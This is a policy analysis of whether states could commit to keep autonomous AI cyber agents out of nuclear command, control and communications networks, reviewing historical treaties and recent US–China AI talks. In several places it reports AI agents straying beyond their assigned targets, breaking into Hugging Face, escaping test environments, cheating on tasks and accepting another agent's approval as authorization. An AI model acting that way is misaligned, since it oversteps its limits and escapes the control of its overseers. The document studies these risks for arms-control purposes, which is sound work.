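Later results suggest that developers can reduce the problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in early December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

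Even the lowest rate matters when a state runs many agents. If 700 agents, about the number involved in the Hugging Face break-in, each cheated 0.8% of the time, five or six of them would cheat on any one task, on average. At 4.1%, about 29 would. The agents at Hugging Face passed their discoveries to one another, so one agent's misconduct could help hundreds of others. Cheating on a task is usually much less serious than entering a forbidden network, so these rates don't measure the chance that an agent would enter one. The differences between models are more informative, because they mean the risk of an agent straying depends heavily on which model a state uses.

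### How far the cases apply to NC3

No AI agent is publicly known to have entered NC3. The known victims of AI agents were companies and public websites that anyone could reach over the internet, and Claude got into some of them through weak passwords. NC3's core networks, by contrast, are isolated and partly analogue. Isolation can fail, because agents have escaped from test computers that their developers thought were isolated, through unknown flaws in one case and a human mistake in others. But escaping from a test environment is a different problem from breaking into a nuclear command network, and no published test has measured whether agents can do the latter.

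Military operations also differ from these tests in ways that could make agents safer. Commanders can name the targets and have people watch the agents work. An impossible task was a major cause of the Hugging Face break-in, and commanders would not knowingly assign one. They would also tell agents that the targets were real, so the agents would have less reason to dismiss a warning system as part of a simulation.

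Other differences point the other way. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls in its public product could reduce a model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. A military agent could not operate under all of these, because some exist to block hacking. Its targets would be better defended than a public data portal, so it would fail more often and have more reason to look for another route. Opus 4.7's mistake could happen as easily in a war as in a test, because an agent may know that a network is real but wrongly conclude that its orders cover it.

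The lack of a public case in NC3 is weak evidence that none has occurred. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish much of what they found. But Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed these incidents only after Reuters had made them public. A government that lost track of an agent in a rival's nuclear network would have far less reason to publish than these companies.

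Agents left their assigned targets without any person ordering it, and their owners were slow to find out. Both problems are relevant to nuclear command systems. OpenAI had complete records of its own agents and every reason to check them, yet it took eight days after the break-in to raise an alert. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a delay that long could take up most of a nuclear crisis.

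## What states have promised so far and how earlier promises held

No government has publicly promised to keep autonomous cyber agents out of another state's NC3. But nuclear-armed states have made promises about related technology, such as warning systems, satellites and reactors, for more than fifty years. Some of these held through wars, though the best-known promise about hacking lasted about three years.

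### Warning systems and satellites

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Under Article 3, each must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them. Urgent messages go over the Washington–Moscow hotline. The agreement has no expiry date.

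Article 3 requires the victim of apparent interference to contact the government it probably suspects, but does not forbid interference itself. The suspected government can then explain the event or deny responsibility, which is useful when the cause is a fault or a third country. By making contact, however, the victim reveals what it has found, and perhaps that its warning system is impaired. Each government also decides for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

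The state responsible for an intrusion has no matching duty to report it. Article 2 requires a government to report an accident with its own weapons, but only if a nuclear detonation is possible. A state that lost control of a cyber agent inside the other state's warning network could therefore stay silent without breaking either article.

Outsiders can hardly judge compliance with Article 3, because the two governments do not publish a list of notices. On a narrow reading, the duty to give notice did not cover the American false alarm of November 1979, because the sensors had detected nothing and no one was known to have interfered with them. Yet that alarm was serious enough for Brezhnev to protest to Carter.

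The duty to announce missile launches has a better record. The 1971 agreement covered only test launches that would fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. A 1988 agreement extended the duty to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' notice. In 2023, after Russia had stopped taking part in most other nuclear arms control with the United States, it said it would keep sending these notices. Both sides have a reason to comply, because neither wants a test to look like an attack. Breaches are also much harder to hide than interference with a warning network, because each side can compare the notices with the launches its own satellites detect.

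In May 1972 the two governments went further and agreed, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on missile numbers, not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". These are the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state uses from outside another state's territory to check that the other state is keeping a treaty.

The ban protected equipment used to verify arms limits, whatever its type. A photographic satellite qualified because it was used to count missile silos. A missile-warning satellite arguably qualified too, since it also recorded missile tests, but a network that carried launch orders did not. The ban probably would not have prohibited copying a satellite's data without disturbing the satellite.

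There is no public evidence that either side disabled the other's satellites while these agreements were in force. In 1975, bright light from Soviet territory affected American satellite sensors, and some officials feared that the Soviets were using lasers to blind them. US analysts concluded that the light came from large fires along broken gas pipelines, according to a 1978 State Department report on Soviet compliance. They reached this conclusion in peacetime and might not have had time in a crisis.

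The good record does not prove that the ban caused the restraint, because each government relied on its own satellites and the other could have attacked them in retaliation. The 1972 agreements limited what each could do to the other's satellites but did not stop either from building or testing anti-satellite weapons, and both continued testing them into the 1980s.

A less familiar agreement comes closer to covering NC3. In June 1989 the two governments agreed to prevent dangerous activities by their armed forces when operating near each other. These included interfering with command and control networks in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. The negotiators were probably thinking mostly of jamming between ships, aircraft and troops. The agreement did not cover spying or operations launched from a distant office, and it applied only in peacetime.

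### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and it took effect in January 1991. Neither may take or encourage any action, direct or indirect, that aims to destroy or damage such a facility. The agreement covers reactors, plants that enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its facilities with their latitude and longitude.

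India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, including on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after a four-day armed conflict. Neither has attacked a listed site, although they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and bombed each other's territory in 2019. During the 2025 conflict, rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, a suspected Pakistani nuclear storage site. A senior Indian air force officer publicly denied the strike.

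The lists may be incomplete. After the first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. A state has reason to omit a secret site, since listing it would reveal its location to an enemy. A list of NC3 networks would make this problem worse, because an enemy could use it to choose targets for hacking.

Self-interest also explains part of this record. An attack on a reactor could spread radioactive material across a shared border, and everyone would see the damage. But the yearly exchange has probably helped, because it gives officials a routine task they have carried out even when the two governments were barely speaking. The agreement is broad enough to cover sabotage by malware at a listed plant. It does not cover spying, and it covers a command post or warning radar only if the site holds nuclear material.

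### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The main precedent for a promise about hacking dates from 25 September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to help its companies compete. They also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review progress, and a hotline would deal with disputes.

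In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge may have reinforced a change that China was already making. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. Washington was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit.

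The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. In December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that managed their networks. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from pleasing the United States.

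FireEye could count break-ins because its customers were the victims and let it examine their networks. No private company has similar access to several countries' nuclear command networks, so a broken promise about NC3 might stay hidden from everyone but the victim.

The pledge also deliberately left out spying for national security. Earlier in 2015, US officials discovered that hackers had taken the personnel files of more than 20 million people from a government agency, and they privately blamed China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, responded with grudging admiration, because American spies would have done the same given the chance. Both governments could stop stealing for companies without losing intelligence they valued, whereas an exclusion commitment would require them to give up, or at least restrict, some of the intelligence they value most.

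### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Also in 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. One is that a state should not, contrary to its obligations under international law, knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its ability to serve the public. The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, and later UN groups reaffirmed the norms.

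Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so it could include its NC3 systems. Even then, the norm would not cover much of what an AI agent might do to them, for three reasons. A nuclear command network does not serve the public the way a power grid does. An agent that only copies data does no damage. And if an agent strays into a warning system and breaks something, its owner can truthfully say the damage was unintentional.

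States have broken the norm several times. Russian military hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and released the NotPetya malware in 2017. On 24 February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The effects spread beyond Ukraine, cutting the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

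A different problem arises when hackers prepare for sabotage but do not carry it out. In February 2024, the United States and several allies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. US officials believed it was getting ready to disrupt those services in a war. China denied involvement. Since the hackers had damaged nothing, it is unclear whether they had broken the norm. Intruders in NC3 could prepare an attack in the same way.

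### Promises that humans will control nuclear weapons

The newer promises concern a state's own nuclear forces. At a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the warning and intelligence work that precedes a decision.

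When Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on narrower wording: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Under this wording, a state could automate its entire warning system as long as a person made the final decision. Neither statement provides for inspections, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check whether a president had merely accepted a machine's advice.

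A UN General Assembly resolution from late 2025 addresses the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It encourages nuclear-armed states to affirm in their published policies that humans will keep control of these systems and that AI will not make launch decisions, but it is not legally binding. About 115 states supported it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten opposed it, including the United States and Russia.

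The United States had already promised human control, so its vote on the resolution cannot have been a rejection of that principle. The resolution goes further than the American promise by treating AI throughout the command system as a source of risk, whereas the Pentagon wants to use AI in early warning. It also links the issue to the elimination of nuclear weapons, an aim that nuclear-armed states accept in general terms but resist in most UN votes. Most of the states that supported the resolution have no nuclear weapons, so their votes show what they want from the nuclear powers rather than what those powers have agreed to do.

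The table applies each commitment to three things a cyber agent might do in a rival's NC3. Some answers depend on how a government interprets the text.

| Undertaking | Copying data | Deliberate disruption | Straying in by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 US–Soviet agreement | Victim must report it if it appears to be dangerous interference | Victim must report it if it could lead to nuclear war | Same as for disruption |
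| 1972 ban on interference and its successors | Allowed | Forbidden for means of verification (since February 2026, only for those used to monitor nuclear tests) | Unclear |
| 1989 US–Soviet agreement | Allowed | Forbidden in peacetime if forces are close and harm could follow | Unclear |
| 1988 India–Pakistan agreement | Allowed | Forbidden only at sites with nuclear material | Allowed |
| 2015 Obama–Xi pledge | Allowed, unless the aim is commercial | Not covered | Not covered |
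| 2015 UN norm | Allowed | Discouraged if NC3 counts as critical infrastructure | Not covered |
| Human-control statements of 2022 and 2024, and the 2025 resolution | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these texts mentions autonomous cyber agents. A government could reasonably argue that a general ban on interference applies to any tool, including an agent. But the bans are narrow, and none forbids the spying that a defender might mistake for preparation for a first strike.

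### The September 2026 summit

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former US officials told Chow that such talks could help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Economic officials therefore handled the subject, although they have no responsibility for nuclear forces or military hacking.

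Xi then visited Washington. The two governments published separate accounts of what he and President Trump had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American version, they established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version has the same two commitments but calls the technology AI rather than "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

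China's account of the leaders' meeting adds that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees this as an echo of the 2024 statement, but the new sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or hacking. It is also vague about how much control is enough. An officer who approves a mission and leaves the rest to an agent could claim to have kept the agent under human control, even if it later enters a warning network on its own.

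The summit also produced a promise that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the Chinese foreign ministry gave few details. The memorandum may matter more for NC3 than the AI channel does, because military officers would be the first to deal with an intruder in those systems. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

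Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that Bessent later described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

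If Bessent meant this literally, his channel would put the duty to report on the owner of the AI, whereas the 1971 agreement put it on the victim of interference. That would fill a gap, because only the owner can say that an agent has gone astray. But the owner has to notice first, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in. The owner would also have to admit that it had been running a cyber operation. A government that finds an unexplained agent in its warning system also needs to be able to use the channel, but neither account mentions a right to an answer.

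### Whether the November talks took place

For weeks neither China nor the United States would name a date for the first meeting of their AI dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

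Bessent sounded more definite in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that on Trump's instructions the United States had begun work on a new round of dialogue with China, and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) also reports that he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the agenda to include checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list these subjects. A week later, EconoTimes found that the talks still had no announced date.

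Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese account of his talks with Xi included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China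 Safety Coordination* (2026).

The leaders discussed AI in November. By 5 December, however, there was no public sign that the separate round of talks had taken place or that the incident channel was working. The officials may have met privately, but they have not published a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or any commitment on nuclear command, control and communications.

Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, warned shortly before the Shenzhen summit against judging these steps as arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She sees them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of unintended escalation. On this view, the channel could succeed without either country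 giving up any cyber operations, as long as it kept one of them from misreading an accident.

The September agreement is limited. Its incident channel might help after an AI agent had entered a warning network, but it gives states no reason to keep agents out. A government could also use the channel to mislead its rival.

### Would anyone answer?

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that Beijing would answer a hotline in a crisis. Several cases support her. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island, senior Chinese officials took hours to return the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China also suspended several military contacts in August 2022,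 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not restore them until late 2023.

The usual explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak for their government until the top leadership has settled on a position, which takes time. Some in Beijing also think crisis hotlines benefit the United States, because a reliable way to manage accidents encourages American forces to take more risks with their ships and aircraft near China. If Chinese leaders think about AI the same way, they may hesitate to make it safer for the United States to probe Chinese networks with AI agents.

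Direct calls between rival militaries have sometimes been answered, however. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned from intelligence reports that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and called again in January 2021 after a mob stormed the US Capitol. Li took both calls. Milley later told the Senate that his task had been to persuade the Chinese that no attack was coming. This is close to the situation an exclusion commitment is meant to address. But the two men knew each other somewhat and had contacts planned, and the United States had noticed China's fear in time.

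Experience with Russia suggests that a communication channel can work without resolving the dispute it is used for. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for missile notices, which are staffed around the clock. The Obama administration reportedly first used this link in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the coming presidential election. Russia replied, but the two governments continued to disagree about what it had done.

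A written channel of this kind would probably suit AI incidents better than a telephone. Technical staff could send the address of a compromised server or a sample of the code, and their superiors would not have to improvise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could be an obstacle. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified the harder problem, which is that the two countries have no shared test for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

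### Russia and the end of New START

Russia did not join the 2022 and 2024 statements on human control. It voted against the 2025 resolution. In 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a broader UN resolution on military AI. Russian diplomats argue that existing international law is enough for military uses of AI and that new rules are premature.

Russian officials take almost the opposite view of cyber operations in general, for which they have sought a binding treaty since well before the AI boom. Western governments have resisted because they doubt that anyone could verify such a treaty and suspect that Russia also wants international approval for controlling what its citizens read. They are also cautious because Russia helped write the UN norm on critical infrastructure and has repeatedly broken it.

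Meanwhile, the older agreements between the United States and Russia have been expiring. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It also kept the 1972 ban on interfering with means of verification. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

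New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, and its ban on interference ended with it. Similar bans survive in two older treaties, signed in 1974 and 1976, but they protect only the means each side uses to check limits on underground nuclear explosions. An attack by either country on the other's verification satellites could still violate other international law, especially if it amounted to a use of force. Quiet interference with a satellite's data would be harder to challenge. China was never bound by the ban, and it has long refused formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

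On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders, also in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI, cyber operations or nuclear command systems. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promised dialogue could still be useful because it is the only planned forum on nuclear risk that includes all three governments. The AI dialogue leaves out Russia, and no one has announced that either forum will discuss NC3.

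## What the proposed commitments would forbid

Since at least 2014, experts outside government have proposed commitments not to launch cyberattacks on NC3, but governments have avoided making them. The earlier proposals cover all such attacks, whether people or software carry them out, while most of the newer ones single out AI. The exact wording matters because a state could keep a loosely worded promise and still frighten its rival.

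### Rules for every cyberattack

One of the earliest proposals came from Danzig (2014), a former US Navy secretary, in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems, according to *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China* (Marks, 2014), a summary for POLITICO Pro. He thought a "fragile norm" might already exist, because the three countries had apparently never used hacking to attack one another physically. He also recommended a norm against attacks on civilian infrastructure, and thought the United States should discuss it with Russia and China even if other cyber conflict got worse.

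Danzig later joined a study group, whose members included Acton and Sagan, that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organization, had set up in 2016. Drawing on the group's discussions, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, suggested that states agree to "refrain from using cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems". This would cover the weapons themselves and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, as well as NC3. But they define a cyberattack as "deliberate actions to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade, or destroy" computer systems or the data on them. This definition doesn't include copying data, and the word "deliberate" seems to exclude accidents.

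Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that even an unintentional intrusion could start a crisis, if the victim believed an attack on its ability to retaliate would follow. A norm against deliberate attacks would not forbid such an intrusion, so their argument for the norm would justify a broader rule.

In their 2021 study, Levite and colleagues proposed steps that Washington and Beijing could each take alone, in exchange for a similar step by the other, or through negotiation. Their list of tempting operations against NC3 begins with spying, which most of the other proposals leave out. They also explained that the two governments had trouble starting talks because the United States wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber weapons, while China wanted the United States to admit that American cyber weapons were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

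American and Russian experts tried to write more specific rules in a Track II dialogue, in which non-officials from rival states talk and pass their results to their governments. They met in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The resulting report, NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), proposes that both countries refrain from "interfering" with nuclear weapons and related systems, including command and warning networks. The experts knew that a victim could mistake spying for sabotage, but "interfering" does not clearly cover a spy who only copies files.

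Another of their proposals partly fills this gap. Any cyber operation "with the potential to disrupt another nation's nuclear deterrence mission" would need approval at the same level as the use of nuclear weapons, which in the United States means the president. The requirement depends on what an operation could do, whatever its purpose, so it could apply to a spying tool that its owner might later use for sabotage.

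An approval procedure would be useful even for actions that both sides have promised not to take, because a system's nuclear role is often uncertain and the procedure would require a senior official to decide doubtful cases. A government could also adopt the procedure without waiting for its rival.

### Rules for AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, is the first detailed proposal about AI. It grew out of talks between experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it proposes a ban on offensive uses. Its main sentence covers AI applications in NC3 that a state develops, deploys or uses "with the intent to cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" to another party's nuclear capabilities. A separate line reads "No cyberattacks on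 NC3 systems and critical crisis communication channels".

Of the proposals, this one most clearly covers spying, because it refers to "unauthorized access", which a spy needs even if he changes nothing. The word "intent" makes it less clear, because a state whose agent had strayed into a warning system could say that it never meant to enter. It is also unclear whether "AI applications in NC3 systems" means AI that a state installs in its own command system, AI that it sends into someone else's, or both.

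Banning development as well as use would be ambitious, because an agent that can break into a well-defended conventional network may need no special features to attack a nuclear one. A state could therefore develop such an agent without naming NC3 as a target. The protection for crisis channels is more practical. If an agent goes astray, the government responsible needs a working line to its rival to explain what happened, and an agent that damaged that line would remove the best chance of doing so.

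In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, shifted attention from nuclear systems to the agents themselves. As they explain in Just Security, they introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". The term's strict definition is useful for research but would make a poor boundary for a commitment. It would exclude the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, because people still made a few of the decisions. It might also exclude an agent that collects public data and tries a little hacking when a website refuses its request.

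Two IAPS researchers, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, proposed a US–China ban in *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, they argue that autonomous agents are a new category of threat that existing laws and policies were not designed to handle. Human hackers who have broken into a network must keep weighing the value of staying against the risk of discovery. Rosen and Kraprayoon think this restrained even aggressive countries but may not restrain agents that work in minutes and can lie dormant for long periods. They also warn that operators could lose control of an agent and be unable to shut it down. These are reasons to treat agents separately from other hacking, although dormant code was a problem long before AI.

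### What Sisson and Jiang would each allow

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals side by side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both are members of a US–Chinese Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Her rule would still allow attacks that a human orders. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim would struggle to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one.

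If both countries followed this rule, a person would have approved every attack on NC3, and neither government could blame a machine. But an agent that had approval at the start could still exceed its instructions later. An agent may also accept approval that didn't come from a person. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent took another agent's "GO" for authorization.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The two authors are closer on attacks that humans order than their language suggests. Jiang's red line applies to autonomous attacks, so it does not clearly forbid an officer from ordering an attack on NC3 and using AI to carry it out.

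Sisson's and Jiang's proposals differ more in how they would define and manage human control. Sisson's rule depends on human control at one moment, the start of the attack. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the same term to justify very different degrees of autonomy. A joint definition could require control for as long as the agent is running.

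An officer could claim meaningful human control by approving a mission to disrupt air defences in a region and letting the agent choose the targets, by approving a list of targets, or by approving every step. Approving every step is hardly practical. If an agent took 1,000 steps in an hour and the officer spent 30 seconds on each, checking that hour's work would take more than eight hours. Approving a list of targets is a more realistic standard, and it would at least make someone ask whether any target has a nuclear role.

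Agreeing on the wording will take work. According to Brookings, the American and Chinese teams in the dialogue saw a need for each country's experts to write a glossary of AI terms, so that each side could understand what the other meant.

Jiang's other addition is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because in the first few hours an agent's owner often won't know what happened. The two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month, but it does not forbid anything.

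### The choices behind the wording

Anyone drafting an exclusion commitment has to settle five questions, and the proposals leave some of them open.

| Question | Narrow answer | Broad answer | What the proposals say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations? | Only those of autonomous agents | All, including those that people run | Danzig, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer and NTI cover all. Rosen and Kraprayoon, Sisson and Jiang focus on AI. The Future of Life Institute focuses on AI but adds a general ban on cyberattacks |
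| Is spying included? | No | Yes | The Future of Life Institute comes closest, with "unauthorized access" |
| Are shared conventional systems included? | No, only purely nuclear networks | Yes, any network with a nuclear role | Mostly unsettled. NTI suggests sharing fewer systems |
| Does it apply in war? | No | Yes | The main wordings set no peacetime limit |
| Who takes part? | Two countries | All nuclear-armed states | Sisson and Jiang address the United States and China, and NTI the United States and Russia. Danzig includes all three. The Future of Life Institute would start with five countries and then add the rest |

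Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are probably the hardest question. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that this entanglement makes a norm considerably more difficult. A promise covering only purely nuclear networks would let an agent enter the satellites and ground stations where a mistake is most likely. If the promise covers every network with a nuclear role, each side must leave alone some of the conventional systems it would most want to disrupt in a war. A government could also exploit the broader promise by sending more of its conventional traffic through protected stations.

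Whether the commitments would apply in wartime depends partly on whether they cover systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state is unlikely to promise to spare an enemy satellite that is guiding attacks on its troops. But a promise that lapsed when fighting began would offer no protection when a government was most likely to fear a first strike. Even a ban that applied only in peacetime would have some effect in war, because hackers often need months inside a network to prepare an attack, and an agent kept out of NC3 until the war began could only start preparing then. This benefit would be smaller if agents worked much faster than people.

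A bilateral agreement is easier to negotiate than one with more countries, but it leaves the victim of an intrusion with more suspects. If only the United States and China had signed, US officials who found an agent in a warning system would still have to consider Russia and North Korea. Under an agreement among all nuclear-armed states, criminals would still be suspects, but all of those governments would have accepted the same rule.

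### An agent in a satellite ground station

Suppose an intelligence service sends an AI agent to spy on a regional military network used to move conventional troops and supplies. An officer has approved the mission. The agent finds a route through a satellite ground station and starts copying data there. Neither the officer nor the agent knows that the station also carries nuclear launch orders.

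The table shows how each wording applies to this case and to two worse ones. It assumes everyone agrees that the station is part of a nuclear command system, which the agent's owner might dispute. The last row is the strictest form of exclusion commitment, which bars autonomous agents from entering at all.

| Wording | The agent only copies data | The agent disables the station without orders | An officer orders the agent to disable it |
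|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig: no cyberattacks | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer: no deliberate attacks | Allowed | Unclear, because no person intended it | Forbidden |
| NTI: no interference, and top-level approval for risky operations | Unclear, but it may have needed the president's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Future of Life Institute: no intentional harm or access | Probably allowed, because the access to nuclear systems was accidental | Unclear, because no person intended it | Forbidden |
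| Sisson: only humans may start an attack | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Jiang: no autonomous attacks | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the definition of human control |
| No autonomous agents in NC3 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the agent chooses its own steps |

The owner of an agent that only copies data could argue under nearly all of these wordings that it had not broken the commitment, even though an exclusion commitment is mainly meant to prevent this case. The victim might argue that planting any code "alters" a computer and is therefore an attack. On that reading, most cyber espionage would count as an attack, and few governments would sign.

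When the officer approved the mission, it had no obvious potential to disrupt nuclear forces, but it gained that potential when the agent chose its route. A government that took NTI's approval rule seriously would therefore have to send the mission to the president in advance if the agent might plausibly reach such a station, or limit the agent to a list of networks that its officials had checked. The list would probably be more workable, and the president would then see only the doubtful cases.

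A state could break a strict ban on entry without knowing it, because the other side has good reason to hide which of its systems have a nuclear role. Forbidding only agents that "knowingly" enter NC3 would be fairer, but any violator could then claim ignorance. The drafters could instead add a duty to withdraw the agent and notify the victim as soon as either the agent or its operators recognise that the system is part of NC3. This would not prevent accidental entry, but it would remove the excuse for staying. A government would still be reluctant to report an intrusion that the victim had not noticed.

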